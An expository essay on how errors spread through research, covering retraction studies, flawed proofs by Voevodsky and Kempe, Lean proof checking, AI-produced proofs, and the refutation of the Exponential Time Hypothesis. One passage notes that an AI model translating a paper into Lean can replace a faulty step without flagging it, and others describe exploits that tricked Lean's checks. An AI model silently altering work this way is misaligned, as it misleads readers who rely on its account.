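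This could also explain why harm appears to grow with distance. Papers that cite retracted work directly may be unusually well cited, perhaps because many are reviews or cover popular subjects. Each further step brings in more ordinary papers, so the median moves towards the norm for the literature. To test this, researchers would need to apply the formula to papers with no link to a retraction. Without that comparison, citation distance shows only which papers were exposed to a retracted one, and the "harm" measured at each distance is weak evidence of what the exposure did.

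Citations can also fall for papers that came before the flawed one and so could not have inherited its error. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) found that retracting a paper reduced citations to its authors' earlier work by an average of 6.9% a year. The loss disappeared when authors reported the error themselves, which suggests it mainly reflected lost trust in them.

### Whether links to retracted papers predict retractions

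If relying on flawed work often makes later papers unsound, papers that cite retracted work should be retracted more often themselves. Mohasel Arjomandi tested this using 10.5 million biomedical papers published between 2015 and 2023. He recorded which ones cited work that journals had retracted by the end of January 2024, then counted retractions up to October 2026.

Journals retracted 0.035% of papers that cited no retracted work, 0.27% of those that cited one retracted paper, and 0.51% of those that cited two. Some of this difference arose because journals often retract many papers at once, and papers in the same journal tend to cite one another. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work still had roughly three times the odds of being retracted.

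However, retraction is so rare that even a threefold increase in risk does not help identify many bad papers. Journals later retracted nine of the 1,000 papers that cited the most retracted work. Many of the 1,000 were reviews, which have long reference lists and are rarely retracted, and excluding reviews raised the number to 22. Even a perfect check of every paper with a retracted reference would have missed 84% of the papers that were later retracted, because they cited no retracted work.

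The association also need not come from errors passing between papers. Papers *cited by* a retracted paper had even higher odds of retraction, by a factor of about 3.8, and an error cannot pass from a paper to its sources. A more likely explanation is that both papers often have the same origin. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake or low-quality research papers, may produce many articles that cite one another. The association is a good reason to look more closely at a paper, but it shows very little about how often unsound results make later ones unsound.

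### Decorative findings and wasted projects

Some critics think that most flawed papers do little damage because little other research depends on them. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni makes this case about his own field in his 2023 Experimental History essay *I’m so sorry for psychology’s loss, whatever it is*. He wrote it after bloggers alleged fraud in papers co-written by Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, who both deny wrongdoing. Mastroianni imagined deleting all of their work and concluded that psychologists' beliefs about the mind would barely change.

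Mastroianni's best evidence is the case of Stapel, who faked at least 58 papers with more than 10,000 citations in total. The official report on the fraud described harm to students, colleagues and institutions, but named no theory that psychologists had to revise. Mastroianni also asked six colleagues how many of the 100 studies in the 2015 replication project they could name. Most of those studies had failed to replicate. Four colleagues could name none, one could name one, and one could name three. He argues that science depends on its best work, so removing weaker papers rarely hurts it. He still finds this disturbing, because if a field can lose its famous findings without consequence, its researchers have not been building on them.

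The argument fits the other evidence that many papers cite work they don't rely on, but it is an informed impression, not a count of what depended on the flawed papers. It is also less reassuring when a whole literature has the same flaw, as with ego depletion. Removing any one ego depletion study would have changed little, but the rest were unreliable too, and researchers had built on the effect they all seemed to support.

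A false finding can also waste years of work even when no later conclusion rests on it, as happened with the failed searches for Aβ*56. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Woo-Suk Hwang, who claimed in 2005 to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Before the work was exposed as fraudulent, scientists around the world spent time and money trying to repeat and extend it, an effort one scientist called a "wild goose chase".

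Azoulay and colleagues also tracked citations to earlier papers on similar subjects after 1,104 biomedical retractions. They used PubMed's keywords to find these papers, whether or not they cited the retracted work, and compared them with other papers from the same journals and times. Citations to the related papers fell by about 6% relative to the comparison group, and the gap grew over the following years. There was no such drop when the reason for the retraction, such as plagiarism, left the findings intact.

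For retractions that clearly invalidated the results, the number of new papers in the field also fell by about 27% relative to comparison fields. NIH funding fell by about three-quarters, but the study counted only grants that led to a paper in the field within three years, so this figure would fall if scientists published less, even if they kept their grants. The drop in papers is therefore more reliable evidence that scientists left the field.

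By contrast, *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues, 2016) found that retractions reduced citations to the retracted papers and their authors, but the penalty did not seem to extend to related papers. The study identified related papers by citations and shared references instead of keywords, which may explain the difference, and a 6% decline is small enough to miss. The evidence that retractions redirect whole fields is therefore suggestive but inconclusive.

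If scientists leave a field after a retraction, the move is not necessarily a loss, because they should leave when they learn that the field's main result was false. But Azoulay and colleagues found signs that scientists also leave for fear of being associated with fraud. When a retraction invalidated the results, related papers lost about 8% of their citations if the cause was deliberate deception, but none if it was an honest mistake. Citations from academic scientists fell by about 5%, while those from company scientists, who presumably care less about academic reputation, hardly changed.

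That fear can drive scientists away from good ideas as well as bad ones. After Hwang's fraud came to light, South Korea cut its investment in stem cell research for five years, and scientists elsewhere avoided the methods in his paper. In 2007 researchers at Harvard showed that some of his lesser claims pointed to a useful way of producing stem cells. Azoulay and colleagues recommend that journals state the reason for each retraction in a standard form, so that scientists can tell which parts of a field are still worth pursuing.

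## Errors in mathematics and machine-checked proof

A false lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) invalidates every proof that uses it, so later results depend more tightly on earlier ones in mathematics than in medicine or psychology. One mistake can leave a whole theory without support. But in most of the well-known cases, mathematicians repaired the proofs and the main theorems turned out to be true.

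### Voevodsky's two mistakes

In the talk *Univalent Foundations*, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky (2014) described serious errors in two of his own papers. One of the papers was on motivic cohomology, a way of attaching algebraic information to shapes defined by polynomial equations. Soon after Spencer Bloch published an earlier, groundbreaking paper on the subject in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1 that left almost all of the paper's claims unsupported. A new proof, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, became public only in 1993, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

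Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper Voevodsky had written in 1992–93. Several groups studied that paper in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky gave a series of lectures while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006. The error had gone undetected for about seven years, and every result that needed the original lemma lacked a valid proof until the repair.

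Voevodsky thought the delay happened because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to follow, comes from an author they trust and looks like arguments they know to be correct.

The other error was in a 1989 paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov about ∞-groupoids. These are algebraic structures that record the points of a shape, the paths between points, the ways of deforming one path into another, and so on through every dimension. They claimed that a fairly strict kind of ∞-groupoid could capture everything about a shape that survives stretching and bending. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that no such structure could represent even the ordinary sphere, so the main theorem had to be false.

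Kapranov and Voevodsky had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson had not found the faulty step in their proof, so other mathematicians had two contradictory arguments and no easy way to tell which was wrong. Voevodsky stayed sure of the theorem until autumn 2013. He later told Nautilus that the theorem was "plainly wrong" and that the problem was more than a gap in the proof.

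The error went undetected for nine years, until Simpson's paper, and Voevodsky, one of the original authors, took another 15 years to accept Simpson's result. He recalled that Simpson's doubts had led other researchers to stop using the theorem, which limited the damage. Their avoidance of it may also have prolonged the disagreement, because nobody who needed the theorem was pressing him to resolve it.

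### Kempe's four-colour proof

In 1879 the English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a flaw in it.

Every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. Kempe removed such a country, assumed that four colours were enough for the rest of the map, and looked for a way to put the country back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. Suppose instead that it has four neighbours, which are red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Kempe started at the red neighbour and followed the chain of connected red and blue countries:

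- If the chain does not reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it turns the red neighbour blue. Red is then free for the missing country.
- If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it cuts the green neighbour off from the yellow one. Swapping green and yellow in the chain that starts at the green neighbour therefore leaves the yellow neighbour alone, and green becomes free.

A country with five neighbours sometimes needs two swaps. Each swap works on its own, but the first can alter the chain that the second relies on. Heawood drew a map on which making both swaps gives two bordering countries the same colour.

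Peter Guthrie Tait had published a different proof in 1880, and Julius Petersen showed in 1891 that it also failed. For a decade the theorem therefore seemed to have two independent proofs, but neither was valid.

Kempe's method was still useful. Heawood adapted it to prove that five colours are always enough. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used Kempe's chains in the first valid proof of the four-colour theorem, 97 years after Kempe's flawed one. A computer worked through well over a thousand cases for their proof. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005.

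### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

The Italian school's errors came from the way the whole field worked. From about 1885 to 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and their colleagues made Italy the centre of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Their greatest achievement was classifying algebraic surfaces. They relied heavily on geometric intuition and often reasoned about the "general" case without defining it precisely or dealing with the exceptions.

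This worked well while the people doing it had excellent intuition, but later results, especially Severi's, were less reliable. In 1946 he claimed that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone, but in 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65 nodes. David Mumford showed in 1968 that another of Severi's claims, made in 1934, was false for a large class of surfaces.

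The Italian school of algebraic geometry lost credibility gradually rather than through a single counterexample, as outsiders realised that they could not tell which of its theorems had real proofs. Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, surveyed the work on surfaces in a 1935 book and became convinced that the subject needed new foundations. He, Bartel van der Waerden and André Weil built much of those foundations from modern algebra. Kunihiko Kodaira and others later re-proved and extended the classification of surfaces.

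Shared lax standards had a similar effect on the ego depletion literature. The outcome was much better in geometry, where the central theorems survived, although it took decades of work to find out which theorems had survived.

### Why false proofs often have true conclusions

Mathematicians usually try to prove statements they already have good reasons to believe, such as worked examples, proofs of special cases or an analogy with a known theorem. By 1879, for example, people had coloured many maps without needing a fifth colour. Mathematicians also find counterexamples to many false guesses before anyone writes a proof.

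When most published statements are true, most flawed proofs can still have true conclusions. Suppose that mathematicians publish proofs of 1,000 statements, of which 950 are true. If 10% of the proofs of true statements are flawed, that makes 95 flawed proofs with true conclusions. All 50 proofs of false statements must also be flawed. About two-thirds of the flawed proofs (95 of 145) then have true conclusions, even though they don't establish them.

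Applying theorems also tends to expose false ones faster than true ones with faulty proofs. Someone who applies a false theorem may eventually reach a contradiction, but if only the proof is wrong, every application gives a correct answer and nobody has a reason to recheck the proof. A false lemma can also be partly true. Voevodsky's lemma was wrong as stated, but the papers that used it needed only the weaker version that he later proved.

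Repairing a lemma can save the theorems that depend on it for the same reason. A lemma may be stated for every object of some kind, while the theorems that use it concern only a few well-behaved objects. A new proof that covers those objects restores support to all of the theorems without any change to their text. The repair may be difficult, however. Bloch's paragraph was replaced by 30 pages.

Some published statements are false. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein keeps a list of errors in published proofs. It includes counterexamples from October 2026 to more than 30 claims about the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The counterexamples came from Axiom Math, a company that has also announced a formal proof of the classification itself, which suggests that the theorem is true despite the false claims about it.

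### How Lean checks a proof

Voevodsky's errors convinced him that the only lasting solution was for computers to check mathematical reasoning. He looked for practical software around 2000 and found none. By 2014 he was doing mathematics with a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs as people write them. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Lean is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and recent AI models have made it possible for them to verify their own papers.

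This short Lean file proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line is a *definition*: a number *n* is even if there is some *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. The *statement* that follows assumes that *m* and *n* are even, labels those assumptions `hm` and `hn`, and asserts that *m* + *n* is even. The proof, which comes after the word `by`, takes numbers *a* and *b* with *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*, then gives *a* + *b* as the number whose double is *m* + *n*. `omega` calls a program that fills in the remaining arithmetic.

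Lean expands these instructions into a proof with every inference written out. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each inference against a fixed set of logical rules. As Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, users have to trust the kernel but not whatever produced the proof. If `omega` has a bug, or an AI model invents a step, the kernel should reject the result.

Most proofs build on earlier results. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, contains many definitions and proved lemmas that anyone can use. In a written paper, an author can apply a lemma to a case it does not cover, and readers may not notice. Lean's kernel accepts the use of a lemma only if the author has proved that each of its conditions holds.

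Lean users can legitimately leave something unproved in two ways, by writing `sorry` in place of a missing proof or by using `axiom` to add an assumption. People use both while a project is under way, but either can leave a gap that is easy to miss. According to the Lean manual, the editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if it relies on a lemma that contains `sorry`. Such a theorem has the formal equivalent of a secondary error.

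The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other results, so it also helps trace dependence. A normal proof uses at most three standard axioms. If any proof the theorem depends on is unfinished, the list includes `sorryAx`, and any assumption added as an axiom appears under its own name.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits "proved" the theorem in a few lines of Lean. Lean can speed up a calculation by running compiled code and accepting the answer as an axiom. The company found an operation on text for which the compiled code and Lean's logic gave different answers, and used the contradiction to derive the theorem. Lean's editor showed the usual check marks, but the axiom list included an extra entry for the compiled calculation.

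An axiom list cannot reveal a fault in the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, but the kernel accepted it only because of a bug. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, excerpted by a user of the forum Tildes, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof three days later to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour.

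One defence is to check important proofs with several independently written kernels. The release notes for Lean (2026) report that an independent kernel called nanoda did not have the same bug. It had a different one, however, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. An honest mistake is very unlikely to do that. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For these it recommends a tool called `comparator`, which checks that the proof establishes a statement written by someone trusted and uses only approved axioms. The tool can also run several kernels.

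### The gap beneath crystalline cohomology

Translating old mathematics into Lean can uncover errors that generations of readers missed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began formalising a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025) note in *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* that Wiles and his collaborators used crystalline cohomology as one of their tools.

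Crystalline cohomology adapts ideas from calculus to number systems in which some divisions are impossible. The integral of *x*² is *x*³/3, but 3 equals 0 in arithmetic modulo 3, so the formula has no meaning there. Mathematicians avoid the problem with *divided powers*, expressions that follow the same rules as *x*ⁿ/*n*! without division by *n*!. In 1965 Norbert Roby constructed the most general algebra with divided powers, and later work on crystalline cohomology used his construction.

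While formalising this material, Antoine Chambert-Loir found that the proof of one of Roby's lemmas was wrong. Buzzard told the story on his blog in December 2024. The written foundations of crystalline cohomology had contained a gap for 59 years. Buzzard never seriously doubted the theory, because mathematicians had used it heavily since the 1970s and would probably have run into a contradiction if it were false. He told other mathematicians about the problem, and Brian Conrad soon found a different proof in the appendix of a textbook by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. Ogus told Buzzard that the appendix also had several errors, but that he thought he could fix them.

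The theory therefore lost nothing, though the episode is better evidence for the reliability of experts' judgement than for that of the written record. A newcomer who followed the references would have reached a wrong proof, with nothing in print to warn them. Rebuilding the construction in Lean was also slow. A year later, *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (Chambert-Loir, 2025) formalised the first steps of the theory that Roby used and left the rest for future work.

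AI then sped up such projects. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform that Claude used. It relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard explained in *FLT*, a post on his Xena Project blog, that Claude had followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument and not the modern proof that he was formalising. Claude's work therefore verifies the theorem but leaves much of the mathematics in the modern proof unchecked.

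### What a check leaves open

Lean can confirm that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives a simple example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement.

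Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a definition accidentally describes no objects at all, every claim about "all such objects" is true, and Lean will accept a proof that has no bearing on the intended subject. A statement's name doesn't guarantee its meaning either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`.

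An expert can quickly check a short statement built from Mathlib's definitions, because Mathlib's maintainers have already reviewed those definitions. Newer mathematics often needs definitions that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. To understand Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups in the classification.

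He considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that its statement is right. This is reasonable because the classification is a complete list, and leaving out or garbling one of the groups would normally make the statement false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not expose a definition that let extra groups onto the list, since that mistake would make the statement weaker and easier to prove.

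A correct statement may still not be the one a paper advertises. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. *The Footprint Moved*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland, reports a similar problem in the site's own work. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved.

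Large proofs are also hard for outsiders to check by machine. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he finished only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most mathematicians would have to rely on someone else's report that such a proof passes.

A formal proof may also follow a different argument from the written proof it accompanies. An AI model that translates a paper into Lean can repair or replace a faulty step without flagging the change. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. It also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but a specialist can still compare one Lean statement with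 one theorem. If the two match, the theorem is proved, even if the paper's own argument is wrong.

The mismatch matters more to people who build on the paper. Mathematicians often borrow a method or an intermediate step from a proof, as Appel and Haken borrowed Kempe's chains. If the step appears only in the written version, no kernel has checked it. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes all of their proofs. Anyone who reuses part of a paper would also need to find the Lean version of that part, if there is one.

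## Withdrawn AI proofs and the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Twice in October 2026, researchers identified within days which results were no longer supported. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. On 26 October, it announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Computer scientists had used this unproved assumption since 1999 to argue that many problems have no fast solution. All of those who used the hypothesis had said they were assuming it, but none of those who relied on the faulty sign knew it was in doubt.

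### How much of the release had formal proofs

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and that the manuscripts concern 372 of them. OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

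About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a complete formal proof. Readers had to check the remaining proofs by reading them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

A result may lack a formal proof because its subject is awkward to formalise, not because the result is doubtful. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives an example from the theory of algorithms. A proof may rely on the fact that a computer can quickly combine a few strings of bits. Researchers consider this too obvious to mention, but in Lean someone has to prove it for a precisely defined machine, which takes a lot of work. OpenAI later added a formal proof of one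 such result, which states that random choices do not help algorithms with very little memory.

### The sign error and its two dependents

The error was in a manuscript that claimed to prove the Hodge conjecture for Weil classes on one family of abelian eightfolds. An abelian eightfold is an eight-dimensional shape defined by polynomial equations, and Weil classes are certain features of its topology. The conjecture is that these features come from smaller shapes inside the eightfold, also defined by polynomial equations.

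According to the history file in OpenAI's repository, the proof took a sign to be +1 when it should have been −1. The error mattered because terms that cancel when their signs are opposite add up when their signs agree. A count that had to be zero was not zero, so a theorem that the proof needed did not apply.

Two other manuscripts, about K3 surfaces, used the same construction. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew all three less than 24 hours after releasing them. The Weil manuscript contained a primary error, and the K3 manuscripts had secondary errors. The proofs failed, but nobody showed that the statements were false, and the Hodge conjecture still predicts the one about Weil classes.

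None of the three had a formal proof. Trying to write one would probably have exposed the mistake, because the proof would have had to show that the count was zero.

The repository's history also records 14 revised manuscripts and 13 updated citations. Leech and colleagues describe the 14 revisions as repairs and consider that number normal for research at this level. On 12 November Xena still counted three withdrawals. That is less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but it includes only errors found so far, and Voevodsky's false lemma went unnoticed for about seven years.

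### Dependence inside the release

The error was found less than a day after the release, so other mathematicians had almost no time to build on the faulty construction. But the error had already spread, because the model had used the construction in its own papers before any of them were public. The Weil manuscript is dated 18 September, almost three weeks before the release.

Other manuscripts in the release also rely on one another. One concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem: whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The manuscript's 62-page argument extends this result to fractions, but Leech and colleagues note that it depends on two other new results from the release, which were unconfirmed when they wrote on 10 October. If the argument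 needs both, a flaw in either would leave its conclusion unproven, even if someone had carefully checked the 62 pages.

Four other papers in the release cite a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced. The theorem rules out zeros in part of the region where mathematicians previously could not. It has a formal proof, and its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. The four papers therefore have a much safer foundation than the Hilbert manuscript had in October, although their own arguments could still be wrong.

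### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis said

The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called *3-SAT*. Its input is a formula such as

(*x* or *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or *y* or not *z*) and (*x* or not *y* or not *z*).

Each bracket, called a clause, contains up to three variables, any of which may be negated. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Here, setting *x* and *y* to true works whatever *z* is.

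There are 2ⁿ ways to set the variables in a formula with *n* variables, so exhaustive search on 100 variables could take about 10³⁰ steps. Researchers had found much faster methods, including one that needs about 1.328ⁿ steps, or two trillion for 100 variables. Each added variable still multiplies that number by 1.328.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) in 1999. It states that, for some constant *c* > 0, however small, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

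The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) concerns *k*-SAT, in which each clause has at most *k* variables. It states that the advantage over exhaustive search disappears as *k* grows. For every number *d* below 1, there is some *k* for which no algorithm solves *k*-SAT in 2ᵈⁿ steps. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH. Experts had never agreed on whether SETH was true.

### The algorithm that refuted it

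OpenAI's model found an algorithm that works for every fixed *k*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, apart from a much smaller factor, as

2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)),

where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) falls towards zero. The exponent therefore eventually drops below *cn* for every positive *c*, which ETH had ruled out.

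The fraction falls so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the best bound does anything cleverer than exhaustive search only for formulas with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version would ever beat the methods people already use to solve formulas in practice.

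OpenAI's formal proof covers a slightly weaker running time that still refutes ETH, and Szeider confirmed that its Lean statement expresses the intended result. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by a Claude model and also formalised in Lean. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) presented another simplification a month later. OpenAI also arranged for Ryan Williams and the two researchers who proposed ETH, Impagliazzo and Paturi, to study its proof.

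### How one hypothesis supported many results

Computer scientists can rarely prove outright that a problem has no fast algorithm, so they often prove a *conditional lower bound* instead. *Hardness and The Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Temper, 2025) gives the general form: if hypothesis H is true, no algorithm solves problem P within a certain time.

The proof usually relies on a *reduction*, a procedure that translates one problem into another. For example, 3-SAT can be reduced to the Clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all connected to one another. The network has one point for each entry in each clause of the 3-SAT formula. Two points are connected if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as *x* and "not *x*" would. A group with one point from every clause, all connected to one another, then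 corresponds to a choice of true and false values that makes the whole formula true.

Suppose the formula has *n* variables and ten clauses for each. The network has three points per clause, or 30*n* in total. An algorithm that solved Clique on *N* points in 2^(*N*/3000) steps would solve these formulas in 2^(*n*/100) steps. A sufficiently fast algorithm for Clique would therefore contradict ETH.

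A formula can have far more than ten clauses per variable, which would make the network too large for this argument. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane solved that problem by proving that any 3-SAT formula can be replaced with a manageable collection of formulas that each have few clauses per variable. MIT's *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2024) introduces this step with the closely related problem of finding a large group in which no two members are connected.

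### Results that lost their support

Fortnow's post on the refutation, published two days after OpenAI's announcement, lists three well-known results that had depended on ETH or SETH.

One is the bound, now false, that the number of steps needed to solve Clique must grow exponentially with the number of points. A formula can describe a Clique problem with one variable for each point, clauses that forbid choosing two unconnected points, and a counter for the size of the group. The counter adds variables only in proportion to the number of points, so the new algorithm can also solve Clique in less than exponential time.

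Another result concerns finding groups of a fixed size *k* in a network of *n* points. Trying every group takes roughly *n*ᵏ steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better as *k* grows. The refutation removes this reason for believing the bound but does not provide a faster method, so the bound may still be true.

The same is true of the *orthogonal vectors* problem, which is to find, among *n* lists of 0s and 1s, two that never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about *n*² steps, and SETH implied that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2 once the lists are long enough.

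The variables of a 40-variable formula can be split into two groups of 20, each with 2²⁰ possible settings, or about a million. Each setting gets a list with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting makes that clause true on its own and 1 if it does not. A setting from one group and a setting from the other make the whole formula true exactly when their lists never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing all the pairs takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, the same as exhaustive search. An algorithm that needed only *n*^1.9 steps would take about 2³⁸. For a formula with *v* variables, the total would be about 2^(0.95*v*), which SETH rules out when *k* is large.

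SETH also supported the belief that no algorithm can compute the edit distance between two texts of length *n* in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. Fortnow cited this bound in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), but warned that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions as strong as SETH.

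### What the reductions are still worth

Every correct reduction is still a theorem. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would still give a fast algorithm for *k*-SAT, but this is no longer a reason to think that orthogonal vectors has no fast algorithm.

Reductions *to* 3-SAT have become more useful because they now allow the new algorithm to be applied to other problems. For example, three-colouring a map with *n* countries can be written as a formula with 3*n* variables, one for each colour in each country. The clauses give every country a colour and keep neighbours different. Because the formula has so few variables, the new algorithm applies with little loss of speed. The same approach works for the more general problem of colouring the points of a network.

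It fails when the translation needs too many variables. The simplest formula for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of *n* cities) needs *n*² variables, one for each city in each possible position. The new algorithm's saving is far too small to make up for that. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for this problem or for Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target.

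Some earlier theorems were useful only if a hypothesis turned out to be false. Carmosino, Gao and colleagues (2015) studied an extension of SETH which said, roughly, that if a *k*-SAT formula has no solution, even checking a supplied proof of this can take almost as long as exhaustive search. The new algorithm refutes the extension too, because running it establishes that a formula has no solution without any supplied proof. Carmosino and colleagues had shown that a refutation would yield new limits on what certain kinds of circuit can compute. Those limits now follow without any assumption, while results that assumed the extension was true are no longer supported.

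### Which hardness conjectures remain

The refutation leaves open the field's best-known conjecture, that P is not equal to NP. This conjecture implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in *polynomial* time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The new algorithm is much slower than that. Tens of thousands of other problems have polynomial-time algorithms if and only if 3-SAT does, so the usual reason for thinking that they have none still stands. For Clique, the refutation removed a strong bound and left the weaker one that rules out polynomial time if P is not equal to NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) described P versus NP in December as still open, and Fortnow did not expect AI to settle it soon.

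Three weeks before ETH was refuted, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted two other popular conjectures. Researchers had believed that no algorithm could bring the running-time exponent below 2 for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, or below 3 for APSP, the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The paper gave algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The change in the 3SUM exponent is enough to refute the conjecture, but for a million numbers it saves only about 1% of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead.

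Williams then used known reductions to refute several related conjectures and to speed up other problems. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note from two years earlier in which Gasarch counted about 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM and a similar number equivalent to the shortest-routes problem. If one problem in such a group has an algorithm that beats the conjectured limit, they all do. The note also shows that the two conjectures had little evidence behind them. Many people had failed to find faster algorithms, and Gasarch thought that none existed.

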